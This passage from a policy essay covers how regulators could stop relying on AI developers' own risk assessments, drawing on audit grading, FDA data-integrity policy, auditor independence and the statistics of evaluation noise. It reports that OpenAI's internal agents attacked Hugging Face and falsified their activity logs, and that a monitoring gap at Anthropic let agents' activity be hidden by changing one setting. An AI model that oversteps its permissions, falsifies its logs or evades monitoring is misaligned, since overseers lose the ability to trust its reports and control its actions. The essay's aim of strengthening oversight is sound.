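A law would also have to distinguish concealment from ignorance. OpenAI's team saw the agents in May and the company said nothing until July, but if its account is right, the delay came from poor communication and not a decision to hide anything. The law could treat a company as knowing about an incident once any employee had written it down. That test is fairly objective, but it would encourage employees to write less down. It seems better to reserve the heaviest consequence for cases where somebody knew about an incident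 and chose not to report it, and to consider failures to notice in the review.

A developer that expects a review to go badly will still be tempted to hide an incident, and the supervisor most needs to hear about incidents at such a developer. Employees can make that more likely by reporting them. California protects employees who tell the authorities about a violation of its frontier AI law, or about a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. But the state decided that OpenAI had no duty to report the Hugging Face attack, so an employee who revealed it would have had to show reasonable cause to believe there was such a danger. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI has since asked the state to strengthen the law. A broader definition of a reportable incident would protect more employees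 who reveal incidents.

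## Audit findings and misleading statements

An auditor who reads a developer's records and repeats some of its tests can discover that its risk assessments are poor before any model causes harm. The auditor might find that the developer broke its own safety framework, that the framework is inadequate, or that the developer misled the people checking it. Deception is the best reason for a supervisor to stop relying on the developer's own assessments, but most audits today are too shallow to detect it.

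### Broken rules, weak rules and false statements

Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to test each new model's cyberattack skills before staff start using it. If it skips the test for one model, it has broken its framework, and an auditor can usually establish this from dated records. Illinois already requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). The FRONTIER Act would require similar audits nationally. These audits would fill a gap, because Gomez, Buick and colleagues (December 2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, found little evidence that anyone was checking whether developers complied with their safety frameworks.

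A developer can breach its framework and still show good judgment, for example by replacing an outdated test that the framework requires with a harder one that assesses its model better.

Proving that a framework is inadequate is harder than proving that the developer broke it. But inadequacy usually matters more, because a developer that follows a weak framework will repeat the same mistake with every model. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the FRONTIER Act for letting licensed verifiers judge adequacy instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. That keeps the standards flexible, but it also means a developer can't be sure in advance what a verifier will consider adequate.

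A developer misleads its assessors if it reports a test it never ran, leaves out bad results, or hides a model from them. Even a developer with an excellent framework can do this, and an assessor who doesn't notice may approve everything else based on false information.

### How accountants grade a weakness

Most audits find something wrong, so a law that ended reliance on a developer's own risk assessments after any adverse finding would soon apply to every developer. Financial auditors in the United States separate minor faults from serious ones by grading weaknesses in a public company's internal controls. These controls are the checks that keep errors out of its accounts, such as having a second person approve large payments. The last column of the table below extends these grades to AI developers.

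| Grade | Meaning in accounting | Possible equivalent at an AI developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deficiency | A control does not let staff prevent or catch errors in time | One test report lacks the required second reviewer |
| Significant deficiency | Less severe than a material weakness, but important enough for the people overseeing the company's reporting to know about | Reviewers often approve test reports without looking at the logs |
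| Material weakness | There is a reasonable possibility that a material error in the accounts would escape notice | Nobody retests models after further training, so the company could miss a dangerous new ability |

The grade depends on what could go wrong, even if nothing has yet, so an auditor can report a material weakness at a company whose accounts have always been accurate. Grading this way would help an AI supervisor avoid the main fault of the bank capital rules, which took effect only after banks were in trouble.

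A material weakness doesn't stop a company from preparing its own accounts, and the auditor can still approve that year's accounts if it has done enough extra checking to be confident in the numbers. Similarly, an AI supervisor could refuse to accept the developer's own conclusion about a model but accept the same conclusion from someone else who has repeated the tests.

A sensible law would let the developer fix an ordinary deficiency without further consequence. A significant deficiency would trigger a review if the developer had not fixed it by the next audit. A material weakness would trigger a review immediately, and the supervisor would stop relying on any assessment that depended on the faulty control. The supervisor would stop relying on all the developer's assessments only if the developer missed the deadline for fixing the weakness, or if the weakness undermined nearly all of them.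 Doing so at the first material weakness would punish developers for problems they could fix in a week and tempt auditors to classify weaknesses as less serious.

It is hard to decide what counts as material. An accountant can compare an error with the company's profits, but AI has no equivalent measure. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues note in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that experts have not agreed on how much a model must change before an auditor should examine it again. A regulator could begin by publishing a list of failures that always count as material, such as not testing a model after further training, and let auditors judge how serious other failures are. The listed failures would then be fairly objective triggers for withdrawing a developer's permission.

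### What an outside assessor can see

Whether an auditor finds a weakness depends heavily on access. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can catch | What the auditor would probably miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; use of the model and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in the paperwork | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment |
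| 2. Moderate | Months; samples of logs, decision records, staff interviews | Sloppy testing; cherry-picked results | Problems in systems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Several years; access to everything | Most concealment; large training runs that the developer did not disclose | Deception that tampers with the monitoring itself |
| 4. Very high | Continuous; several audit teams, surprise inspections, checks on hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

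In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered level 1 the best current practice. They thought level 2 would be achievable by the middle of the year but did not expect level 3 before early 2027, even with heavy investment. They very roughly estimated that audits would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at level 1, $1 million or more at level 2, and several million dollars a year at the top two levels. These sums are small for a company that spends billions on development, so the main obstacles are probably technique, staffing and getting the developer's consent.

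A supervisor should be careful about relying on a clean audit. At level 1, the auditor largely accepts the company's statements without checking them, so a favorable report is almost no evidence that they are true. An accurate audit of one system can also be misleading about the company as a whole, because a developer's main public model might have excellent safeguards while a version built for one customer, or used only by staff, has far weaker ones.

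Charnock and colleagues recommend embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators work in the developer's offices with access similar to an employee's. METR tried this at Anthropic in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents. The system covered only activity labeled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, so changing a single setting could hide an agent's activity from it. METR said the flaw was "highly non-obvious" to someone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. In October, METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents, and OpenAI then widened that monitoring.

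Testing a finished model from outside would not have revealed flaws like these. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the same point about the Hugging Face attack, which arose long before any public release. On the accounting scale, a simple way around monitoring could be a material weakness even if no agent had ever used it. But Anthropic took less than 24 hours to fix another of the flaws METR found, which is a good reason to let a developer repair a weakness before it loses its permission.

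Embedded assessors still see only what the developer lets them see. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, they spent six days at OpenAI and could not query the model involved. OpenAI could also redact nearly any nonpublic information from their report. Charnock and colleagues want assessments to run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every three months and redactions only for sensitive information. Anthropic has moved some way towards this. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments.

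Brundage and colleagues suggest that if a developer refuses access without adequate justification, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, or assume that the missing evidence is unfavorable. A law could make such a refusal a useful trigger, because it is easy to establish that the auditor asked for the logs and the developer refused. An arbitrator might still have to decide whether the developer's reason was good enough.

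### Why deception is different

A poor test for biological weapons casts doubt on a developer's findings about biology, but its cyber tests may still be good. A lie about the biology test casts doubt on the cyber results too, because the supervisor relies on the developer to report honestly what it did in every area. Better test methods won't solve that problem. Deception is therefore the strongest candidate for ending that reliance almost automatically.

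A misleading statement can be a fairly objective ground for losing permission if the developer kept good records. Suppose a developer tells its verifier that it gave a model 200 attempts at each hacking task, and the logs show 20. The verifier can tell that the statement was false without a theory of catastrophic risk. It would still have to judge whether the error was material, meaning whether the true number could have changed its conclusion. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that the FRONTIER Act needs records made at the time. In this example, staff who reconstructed the logs six months later might repeat the false number.

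Intent is much harder to establish. The writer might have mistyped the number or copied it from the test plan without knowing that the testers had stopped early, or a manager might have changed it to impress the verifier. If the law required proof of a lie before withdrawing permission, the developer could keep assessing its own models through years of litigation about who knew what.

### How the FDA treats data it cannot trust

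The FDA largely avoids this problem. In the late 1980s, investigators discovered that some makers of generic drugs had bribed agency staff or submitted false data. At least one had tested a brand-name drug and presented the results as its own product's. Under a policy adopted in 1991, the FDA ordinarily suspends its scientific review of an applicant's affected applications if it finds a pattern of wrongful acts that raises significant questions about the applicant's data. The suspension lasts until the FDA knows which data are reliable.

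Wrongful acts include fraud, bribery and untrue statements of material fact. They also include submitting data made unreliable by a pattern of errors, even if the errors came from incompetence or negligence. The FDA can therefore stop relying on a company without proving that anyone meant to deceive it. It also doesn't have to show that milder measures have failed or would fail, as it must when it disqualifies a laboratory.

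The company has to do several things to regain the FDA's trust:

1. It cooperates with the investigation, identifies everyone involved, and removes them from any substantive authority over matters the FDA regulates.
2. It has qualified outside consultants take part in an internal review to find any other wrongful acts.
3. It commits in writing to a plan for correcting the problems, which may include repeating studies.
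4. The FDA inspects the company to check that the plan has worked.

The policy can apply to part of a company. In February 2009, after finding falsified data, the FDA stopped reviewing applications that depended on data from one Indian factory owned by Ranbaxy, a generic drug maker. Ranbaxy's other sites could still apply. But a former employee had first warned the FDA in 2005, so a rule that depends on an agency finding can take effect years late. An AI law could reduce the delay by setting a deadline for investigating any credible allegation that a developer had misled its assessors.

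For a suspension to matter, the law would also have to require an outside assessment before the developer releases its next model. Suspending the review of a new drug is enough to keep it off the market, but an American AI developer could release a model even if the government refused to read its risk assessment.

### An honest mistake can still end reliance

The FRONTIER Act's ban on false statements, by contrast, has the good-faith exemption described earlier. That is fair for a law that imposes fines. Without the exemption, a developer could owe $1 million a day for an honest mistake, and its lawyers would probably let it publish very little.

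The exemption would be a poor test of whether to rely on the developer's next assessment. If the writer copied "200 attempts" from the test plan in good faith, the developer shouldn't pay a fine, but it evidently has no reliable way to check the claims in its reports. The supervisor has good reason to stop accepting those reports until the developer can check them reliably.

AI developers also face a version of this problem that drug companies mostly don't, because their own models can falsify the evidence. OpenAI's agents did this to their activity logs during the attack on Hugging Face. A developer that unknowingly gave such logs to an auditor would be acting in good faith and would probably owe no penalty under the FRONTIER Act. Under a policy like the FDA's, the supervisor could still suspend reliance on everything from the same logging system. That seems right, since the auditor has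 received false evidence regardless of who wrote it.

A law could therefore use two standards. A materially false statement to an assessor would automatically suspend reliance on the assessments it affected, whatever the reason. If there was proof that somebody responsible knew the statement was false, the suspension would extend to all the developer's assessments, and the developer would have to go through something like the FDA's four steps. A developer that corrected its own error before anybody else noticed should face only a review.

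### Auditors whom the developer chooses and pays

This all assumes that auditors will report what they find. Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer would choose and pay its own government-licensed verifier. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions from the energy company Enron and approved its books before both collapsed. An auditor of an AI developer could face more pressure than Andersen did, because it may also need the developer's cooperation to access the next model.

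In its open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation groups, says that evaluators should have full editorial control and that no developer should own or govern them. It also says they should have no other significant business with the developer and accept no payment that depends on their findings.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds large gaps in AEF-1, the forum's more detailed independence standard. The standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, so an evaluator could be negotiating for a much better-paid job at the developer while writing the report. AEF-1 also can't stop evaluators from worrying that they will lose future access if they write a harsh report. These criticisms are mostly persuasive, but an outright ban on people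 with ties to developers would exclude many of the few people who can do the work. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a developer's recent employees do narrow technical jobs on an audit without leading it. Another partial remedy comes from American bank supervision, where certain senior examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised.

Limits on how much an auditor earns from one client will be hard to meet. In financial auditing, a client is often considered a threat to a firm's independence once it pays 10 or 15 percent of the firm's annual fees. A firm with equally large clients would need at least ten of them to stay within a 10 percent limit, or seven to stay within a 15 percent limit. Only a handful of AI developers are very large, so a specialist auditor would need plenty of other work.

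Changing who pays would be more effective. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a fund that all participating developers pay into and an independent body administers. Brundage and colleagues also mention industry levies and payment by insurers, who lose money if they underestimate a risk. Insurers may be less suitable for catastrophic risks, because an insurer with a $1 billion policy limit has little financial reason to care whether a disaster costs $2 billion or $200 billion. None of these arrangements would remove the lure of a future job, and a fund would not guarantee access. A legal right to inspect the next model would address access more directly.

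Auditors also need oversight. Brundage and colleagues want a body modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after Enron to inspect the auditors of public companies. The new body could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation for bad work. The FRONTIER Act would partly meet this need by licensing verifiers. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that the bill would also require GAO to examine every year whether the audit industry remains independent of the AI industry. California has taken a smaller step with a new registry of AI evaluators, according to Johnson (2026) in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

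### When two auditors disagree

Even honest auditors may reach different conclusions about the same developer. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) says that assessors often design and analyze their tests differently, and a lack of technical standards can make their work inconsistent. A developer could exploit this by hiring the auditor with the most lenient methods.

Using two auditors would help, but the law has to specify what happens when only one finds a serious fault. In an invented example, each auditor catches an unsound developer 80 percent of the time and wrongly faults a sound one 10 percent of the time, and their errors are independent.

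| What triggers the consequence | Unsound developer caught | Sound developer wrongly caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One auditor, working alone, finds a fault | 80% | 10% |
| Either of two auditors finds a fault | 96% | 19% |
| Both auditors find a fault | 64% | 1% |

An adverse finding from either auditor would be a good trigger for a review, because it would miss very few unsound developers and a false alarm would lead only to a second look. Adverse findings from both would be a much safer ground for ending reliance on the developer's own assessments. If the auditors still disagreed after the review, an official or a third auditor would have to decide. The numbers would be worse in practice, because two auditors who receive the same incomplete records will often make the same mistake. The AI Evaluator Forum wants developers to embed several organizations and let them publish how their conclusions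 differ, which would at least make the disagreements visible.

### Findings that an auditor would rather not make

An auditor who knows that one sentence could end a developer's permission to assess its own risks may soften that sentence. The developer is the auditor's client and will fight the finding, perhaps in court, and the auditor will look reckless if the finding turns out to be wrong. A more severe consequence can therefore lead to fewer adverse findings.

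The law could make the auditor's job less daunting by having the auditor report the facts and grade the weakness, while an official decides whether to stop relying on the developer's own risk assessments. A scale of grades also helps, because an auditor who could only approve or issue a ruinous finding would usually approve. Brundage and colleagues suggest protecting auditors from lawsuits over work done in good faith. They also cite evidence from financial auditing that results improve when the lead auditor has to sign the findings. The developer should be able to correct factual errors in a draft, but the auditor should keep a record of the changes, so that an overseer can see whether a "material weakness" was downgraded to a "significant deficiency" after the auditor met with the developer.

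### An evaluator that can only write a report

Rosenbacke and colleagues make a more basic objection: most embedded evaluators have no power to act if the developer ignores them. Bank supervisors aren't paid by the bank, and they can escalate a concern from a question to a warning to an order, and ultimately freeze a product or block a dividend. An evaluator with a desk in the building and a right to publish has none of these powers, so Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that it is an auditor rather than a supervisor.

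They would let the outside team halt a short, published list of actions, such as starting a very large training run or letting agents operate outside a sandbox. Charnock and colleagues propose a milder process, in which a serious concern would go to a named senior employee, then to the developer's board, and eventually to the government if the company still did not respond. They admit that the last step may be hard to arrange while assessments are voluntary. METR's public report on its pilot at Anthropic describes no formal escalation process. That did little harm because Anthropic fixed serious flaws quickly, but METR would have had few options if Anthropic had refused.

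Giving evaluators the power to stop a developer could make them even more likely to soften their findings, since every serious finding would become a confrontation with the company hosting them. The power may also go unused. Rosenbacke and colleagues themselves mention the Swiss financial regulator, which had worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

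For decisions about reliance, an evaluator needs the right to report an unresolved material weakness or a false statement directly to the supervisor without the developer's consent, and the supervisor needs a deadline for responding. The evaluator probably doesn't need the power to stop anything. Once the supervisor confirmed that a statement was materially false, reliance on the affected assessments would be suspended immediately. The evaluator could then report its findings without also having to decide the developer's future.

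## Inconsistent or unreproducible methods

An evaluator might find nothing false in a developer's report, yet get a very different score when repeating one of its tests. Such a difference seems a promising ground for ending reliance on the developer, because anyone can compare two scores without having to prove a lie or wait for an accident. A law would have to specify how large a difference is too large, since scores on AI tests vary a lot for innocent reasons.

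### Three ways a method can fail

A result is repeatable if the developer can rerun its own test on the same model and get about the same score. It is reproducible if an outsider with the same model, tasks and software can get about the same score. A method is consistent if the developer keeps the same tests and thresholds from one model to the next, or gives a reason for changing them.

| Failure | Example | Likely explanations |
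| --- | --- | --- |
| Not repeatable | A developer reports that its model solved 20 percent of hacking tasks, but its own rerun gives 45 percent | The test was too noisy to support a conclusion, or the staff don't know exactly what they ran |
| Not reproducible | The developer gets 20 percent every time, but an outsider with its files gets 45 percent | The report leaves out something that affects the score, or the outsider made a mistake |
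| Not consistent | The developer replaces a test that its last model nearly passed with a harder one, without saying why | The old test had worn out, or the developer chose a method that would give the answer it wanted |

A developer can avoid all three failures and still be wrong. If it always uses a poor prompt and allows one attempt per task, it will get the same low score every time, and so will an outsider who copies its method.

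### Why honest results differ

Models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can solve a task once and fail it the next time. Testers also differ in how hard they try. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a cyber test in which the company made between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge, depending on the model and the difficulty, and counted a challenge as solved if any attempt worked. A model with a 2 percent chance of success on each attempt would solve a challenge about 18 percent of the time with 10 attempts and 98 percent of the time with 200. An outsider who didn't know the number of attempts could easily reach the opposite conclusion from Google's.

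Developers sometimes miss simple techniques as well. In a review of its first year under its own safety policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic methods such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought there was little risk that it had substantially underestimated its models.

The two teams may not even be testing the same model. Google ran its full set of weapons tests on an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro and only limited tests on the final one, because other tests had shown no material change in ability. That is a reasonable way to save time, but anyone testing the released model would not be repeating Google's full set of tests.

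Finally, once models solve nearly every task in a test, it can no longer distinguish a capable model from an extremely capable one. Google has retired several older cyber tests because they added little to the results of its main one. When a test stops being informative, the developer has to change its method, and the new scores will not be comparable with the old ones.

### How much difference is noise?

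Suppose a model with a true success rate of 50 percent takes a test of 100 tasks. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured score and the true rate, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. If the developer and an outsider test the model independently, both scores contain this error, so the standard error of the difference is 5 × √2, or about 7 points. Ninety-five percent of the time, the two scores will be within 1.96 times that, or about 14 points. The developer could report 44 percent and the outsider 57 percent without either making a mistake.

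This assumes that each team draws its own tasks from a large pool. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) distinguishes between noise from the choice of test questions and noise from a model answering the same question differently each time. Rerunning the same tasks removes the first kind. For example, if the model has a 90 percent chance of solving each task in one half of the set and a 10 percent chance of solving each task in the other half, its overall rate is still 50 percent, but two runs on the same tasks should usually differ by no more than about 8 points. If each team averages ten attempts at every task, the difference should usually be less than 3 points.

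Comparing results task by task (paired comparison) is also useful when two models differ. In Wang's example of HumanEval, a test with 164 programming questions, comparing two typical models' overall scores can detect only differences of about 11 points or more. Pairing lowers that minimum to 8 points, and pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4. An outsider checking a developer's results should therefore start with the developer's own tasks, but would also need some new ones, because a result can be perfectly repeatable on 100 tasks that happen to be unusually hard.

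Published comparisons often don't account for any of this. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing models, re-analyzes a public ranking and finds that a third of the gaps between neighboring models are not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

### When another model grades the answers

Adding tasks helps much less if the disagreement comes from the grader. Many tests ask for open-ended answers and use another AI model to score them. *CyclicJudge* (2026) reports scores from five graders, including versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude, on a conversation test called MT-Bench. In the default setup, differences in the graders' leniency accounted for more than 94 percent of the variance in the overall score. Two teams with different graders could therefore get different results from identical answers.

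In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that the usual standard errors, which ignore the choice of grader and the wording of its instructions, were 53 to 70 percent smaller than the corrected ones in applications on safety and ideology. If the same were true of the 100-task test above, its standard error would be 11 to 17 points, and two independent runs could differ by roughly 30 to 46 points.

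A lenient grader is lenient on every task, so adding tasks makes the result look more precise without correcting the error. Messing found that the usual 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value less often as the data grew. The simplest remedy is for the developer to hand over its grader and instructions along with the tasks. Hacking tests can often avoid the problem, because a program can check whether the model retrieved hidden text from the target.

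### A tolerance fixed in advance

The regulator can make "unreproducible" an objective trigger by setting the largest acceptable difference between results before anyone reruns the test. Otherwise the developer can dismiss any difference as noise, and a hostile official can treat it as a failure. The limit should depend on the number of tasks. The figures below assume a 50 percent success rate, separate sets of tasks and the same grader.

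| Tasks in each run | Standard error of one score | Difference that chance could explain, at the 95 percent level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 14.4 points | 40 points |
| 100 | 5 points | 14 points |
| 400 | 2.5 points | 7 points |
| 1,600 | 1.25 points | 3.5 points |

The 95 percent level would be too strict for a rule that ended reliance automatically. Even if a developer's methods were sound, one repeat in 20 would fail by chance, so a regulator that repeated 40 tests a year would have an 87 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. At the 99.9 percent level that chance falls to 4 percent, but the tolerance on 100 tasks grows from 14 points to 23. It makes more sense to use the narrower tolerance to trigger a larger rerun, and to impose consequences only if the gap persists.

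A worse problem is that the rule would reward small tests. In the first row of the table, a developer with only 12 tasks could be off by 39 points and stay within the tolerance. *Equivalence testing* avoids this by requiring evidence that the difference is small, so an inconclusive result does not pass. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this approach, with bounds fixed before the test. It also compares two samples from the same model to check that the method doesn't find a difference where there is none.

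Suppose a regulator set the bounds at 10 points. A developer with 100 tasks could not pass even if the two scores were identical, because the true difference could still be 14 points either way. With 400 tasks, it would pass if the two scores differed by no more than about 3 points. This rule would give the developer a good reason to build bigger tests or make more attempts at each task.

The regulator should also check whether a difference in results affects the conclusion. If the danger threshold is 60 percent, a score that moves from 12 to 28 on a rerun is embarrassing but leaves the model well below the threshold. A move from 50 to 66 leaves it unclear whether the model has crossed the threshold, and the regulator should stop accepting that finding until somebody explains the gap. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order such a rerun, but it doesn't define how much the scores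 may differ.

### Google's new thresholds before Gemini 3

A developer can also change the threshold instead of the test. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) had fairly concrete thresholds in its February version. In September, about two months before releasing Gemini 3 Pro, Google replaced them with vaguer ones.

| Risk | February 2025 threshold | September 2025 threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
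| Cyberattacks | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to cut their overall cost by a factor of ten or more | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Helps a low-resourced actor enough to substantially increase its ability to cause mass casualties | Helps low- or medium-resourced actors enough to cause additional expected harm at severe scale |
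| Automated AI research | Speeds up AI progress substantially from 2020–2024 rates, for example by doubling it | Speeds up AI progress substantially from historical rates |

Google also dropped a separate threshold for models that could drastically cut the cost of complete cyberattacks on poorly defended organizations.

The change probably mattered most for weapons. Google sets an "alert threshold" below each critical threshold to warn that a model may reach the critical level before the next assessment. An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had met the alert threshold for weapons, and Google could not at first rule out that it had also reached the critical level. Gemini 3 Pro did not meet the alert threshold under the revised framework, although it did notably better than Deep Think on one biology test and about the same on another. Google does not report whether Gemini 3 Pro would have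 met the old alert threshold.

In cybersecurity, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest challenges in Google's existing test, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. It met the alert threshold, but Google judged it below the critical level, mainly because it solved none of 13 new challenges that simulate complete attacks. With only 13 challenges, a model that could complete one in five attacks of this kind would still fail all of them about 5 percent of the time.

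Google has given reasons for both changes. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) write that the company "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest measures. Google says it now assesses the harm a model might add in the real world, whereas before it looked mainly at ability in isolation. It built the harder cyber challenges because it expected models to outgrow the old ones, which they soon did. It also kept its safeguards for weapons and cyber risks as a precaution.

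Watchorn and Frederiksen, of the campaign group Electronic Frontiers Australia, argue that Gemini 3 Pro may have crossed the old cyber threshold. The scores don't establish this, because the old challenges test single steps, such as exploiting a known vulnerability, and a model can be good at those without making a whole attack ten times cheaper. But Watchorn and Frederiksen are right that outsiders have trouble telling a real improvement in safety from a reclassification. Google published both cyber scores, which helps a lot, but applying the old and new thresholds to the same model would have helped more.

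The new wording is also a less objective trigger. A tenfold cut in cost is hard to measure, but experts could at least argue about the same number. The EU's Code calls for measurable risk tiers, and it is hard to see how an outsider would measure "additional expected harm at severe scale". METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows that a developer could be more specific. Its sample cyber threshold is the ability to solve, half of the time, challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours.

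### Changes at Anthropic and OpenAI

Like Google, other developers revise their frameworks. According to METR, all twelve company policies it compared provide for updates. Anthropic, for example, put five versions of its policy into effect between February 24 and July 8, 2026.

Two of Anthropic's changes came shortly before important releases. On May 14, 2025, it narrowed its security standard so that it no longer required protecting dangerous models' weights against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under that standard. Anthropic called the revision minor. The revision changed the safeguards rather than a danger threshold, but it relaxed the standard just before Anthropic had to meet it.

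On May 26, 2026, Anthropic revised CB-2, the higher of its two weapons thresholds, "to better track the threat model of concern". The old wording had focused on helping expert teams with moderate resources rather than on replacing scarce experts. Two weeks later, the company released Mythos 5, for which it found the CB-2 judgment "much less clear" than before.

ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* quotes Anthropic's view that the change merely clarified what the threshold had always meant, and that its past arguments for why models fell below it still work. That may well be true, and the timing alone doesn't show otherwise. Anthropic could easily check by having an outside reviewer apply both wordings to Mythos 5. If the change was only a clarification, they should give the same answer.

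Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began the rewrite after a serious breach and after its Astra model neared the threshold for critical cyber risk. Under the framework then in force, reaching that threshold would have required safeguards during development, even if OpenAI had no plans to release the model. A company should revise its rules after a breach, and the rewrite also included new monitoring that uses a lot of computing power. But an outsider can't tell from the timing alone whether the breach or the approaching threshold prompted the rewrite.

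A trigger should therefore not depend on motive. A regulator could require a developer to publish its thresholds and main tests before testing a new model, and to record any later change and the reason. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies of most revisions, which makes changes easy to find. If a developer changed a threshold after seeing the results and gave no reason, the regulator would not accept the finding. If it gave a reason, someone other than the developer would have to decide whether it was good.

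### When many banks measured the same portfolio

A regulator might also want to know whether different developers would reach the same conclusion about the same model. The Basel Committee has tried something similar with banks that are permitted to use their own risk models. In exercises published in 2013, it gave many banks identical hypothetical investments and asked each to calculate the risk.

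In the trading exercise, 15 banks assessed the same diversified portfolio, and the capital each would have had to hold against it ranged from about €13 million to €34 million. In a separate lending exercise, 32 banks assessed many of the same governments, banks and large companies. They mostly agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but not on how risky each borrower was. If each bank had used the typical bank's estimates instead of its own, some banks' capital ratios would have moved by as much as 2 percentage points from a benchmark of 10 percent, though 22 of the 32 would have stayed within 1 point.

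These results justified questioning the outliers, but they could not show which banks were wrong. Governments and large companies default so rarely that no bank had many past defaults to check its estimates against. Some of the spread in the trading exercise arose because supervisors had imposed different requirements on different banks. Banks had also made different but legitimate choices, such as how many years of market data to use. If one bank had included the last crash in its data and the other 14 had not, the outlier's estimate might have been the only sensible one.

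An AI regulator could run the same kind of exercise by asking every large developer to assess one openly available model. The developers might agree that the model was more dangerous than its predecessor but disagree about whether it had crossed a threshold, just as the banks agreed on rankings but not on levels. The results would be a poor reason to revoke a developer's permission to assess its own risks. If outliers lost their permission, developers would copy one another's methods, and the exercise would not reveal a mistake they all shared.

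Conflicting test results can be easier to resolve in AI than in banking. If one team gets the model to complete a dangerous task and four teams do not, the model can do the task. The regulator could then ask the other four why they missed it.

### Would consistency freeze bad methods?

The best objection to any consistency rule is that it could keep developers using tests they know are bad. If Google had to keep using its 12 old cyber challenges, its next few models would probably all score 12 out of 12, and nobody would learn which was the most dangerous. Even a mild rule could discourage improvements. Anthropic once replaced the autonomy tasks named in its policy with ones it considered stronger, and later listed this among the instances where it might not have followed the policy exactly. A developer that risked losing its permission over such a change might keep the weaker tasks.

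But a developer can run the old and new methods side by side and publish both results, as Google did with its cyber challenges. Running an automated test twice takes little compute compared with training a model, and comparing two thresholds may require no new tests, since the developer can apply both to the same evidence. If both methods give the same result, the change is probably harmless. If the model is above the danger threshold under the old method but below it under the new one, an outsider should examine the change before the regulator accepts the new result.

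An AI developer could adopt a more cautious method immediately but need a review before adopting one that made its models look safer, as a Canadian bank does when it changes its risk model. The old method would also need an expiry date, because an outdated test will keep giving alarming scores for every new model. For example, a developer could drop the old test after reporting results from both methods for two models in a row, unless the regulator objected in writing.
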